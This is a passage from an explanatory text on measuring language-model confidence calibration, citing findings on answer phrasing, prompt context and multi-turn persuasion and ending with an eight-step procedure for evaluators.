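The way an answer is written can affect a model's stated confidence more than whether the answer is correct. Kim and Kang gave models ready-made answers to trivia questions and asked how confident they were in each. Models stated 11.4 points more confidence when a correct answer appeared in its standard form than when it appeared in another accepted form. Across all four question sets, correct answers received 5.6 points more confidence than plausible wrong ones. The wrong answer received more confidence in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%.

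Token probabilities were even more sensitive to context. The same answers had an average token probability of 15% after a bare question and 73% after the prompt that had produced them, which also asked for confidence. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change in context reversed whether stated confidence or token probabilities were better calibrated. A correction fitted to token probabilities in one context did not work in the other.

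A model's calibration can also change during a conversation, which a test that stops after the first answer would miss. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a user try to talk models out of their first answers. On trivia questions, the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence rose from 22 to 42 points, while Gemma 2 9B's rose only from 26 to 31.

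### A procedure for evaluators

1. Use the prompt, response scale, reasoning setting and stage of conversation that people will use in practice. Repeat the test with several equivalent wordings and report how much the results vary.

2. Choose at least six signal strengths between about 0.1 and 3, with many different items at each. If only ordinary questions are available, sort them by difficulty before seeing the model's answers, and don't describe difficulty as signal strength.

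3. Ask about each possibility in a separate conversation. With a 50% prior, half the difference between the two log-odds gives the implied strength, and half their sum gives the pull toward whichever possibility the question names. Suppose a model answers 57% for green and 53% for purple after the weak spade. The first answer alone implies a weight of 2.8, but the two together imply a weight of about 0.8 and a pull of 0.2 toward the named deck.

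4. Include evidence that carries no information, such as a card from one of two identical decks. The answer should stay at the prior. The unknowable questions that ffrench-Constant and colleagues used are a less reliable control, because models beat random guessing on them and the answer options may have contained clues.

5. Count refusals. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each one as a random guess with 25% confidence, because dropping them would flatter models that refuse the hardest questions.

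6. For each signal strength, report the number of items, the signed error, and the weight with its confidence interval.

7. Fit any recalibration on separate items, then check it at each signal strength and on a task that played no part in the fitting.

8. Tell users how often the model is right on similar questions, and give the likelihood ratio for each range of stated confidence.
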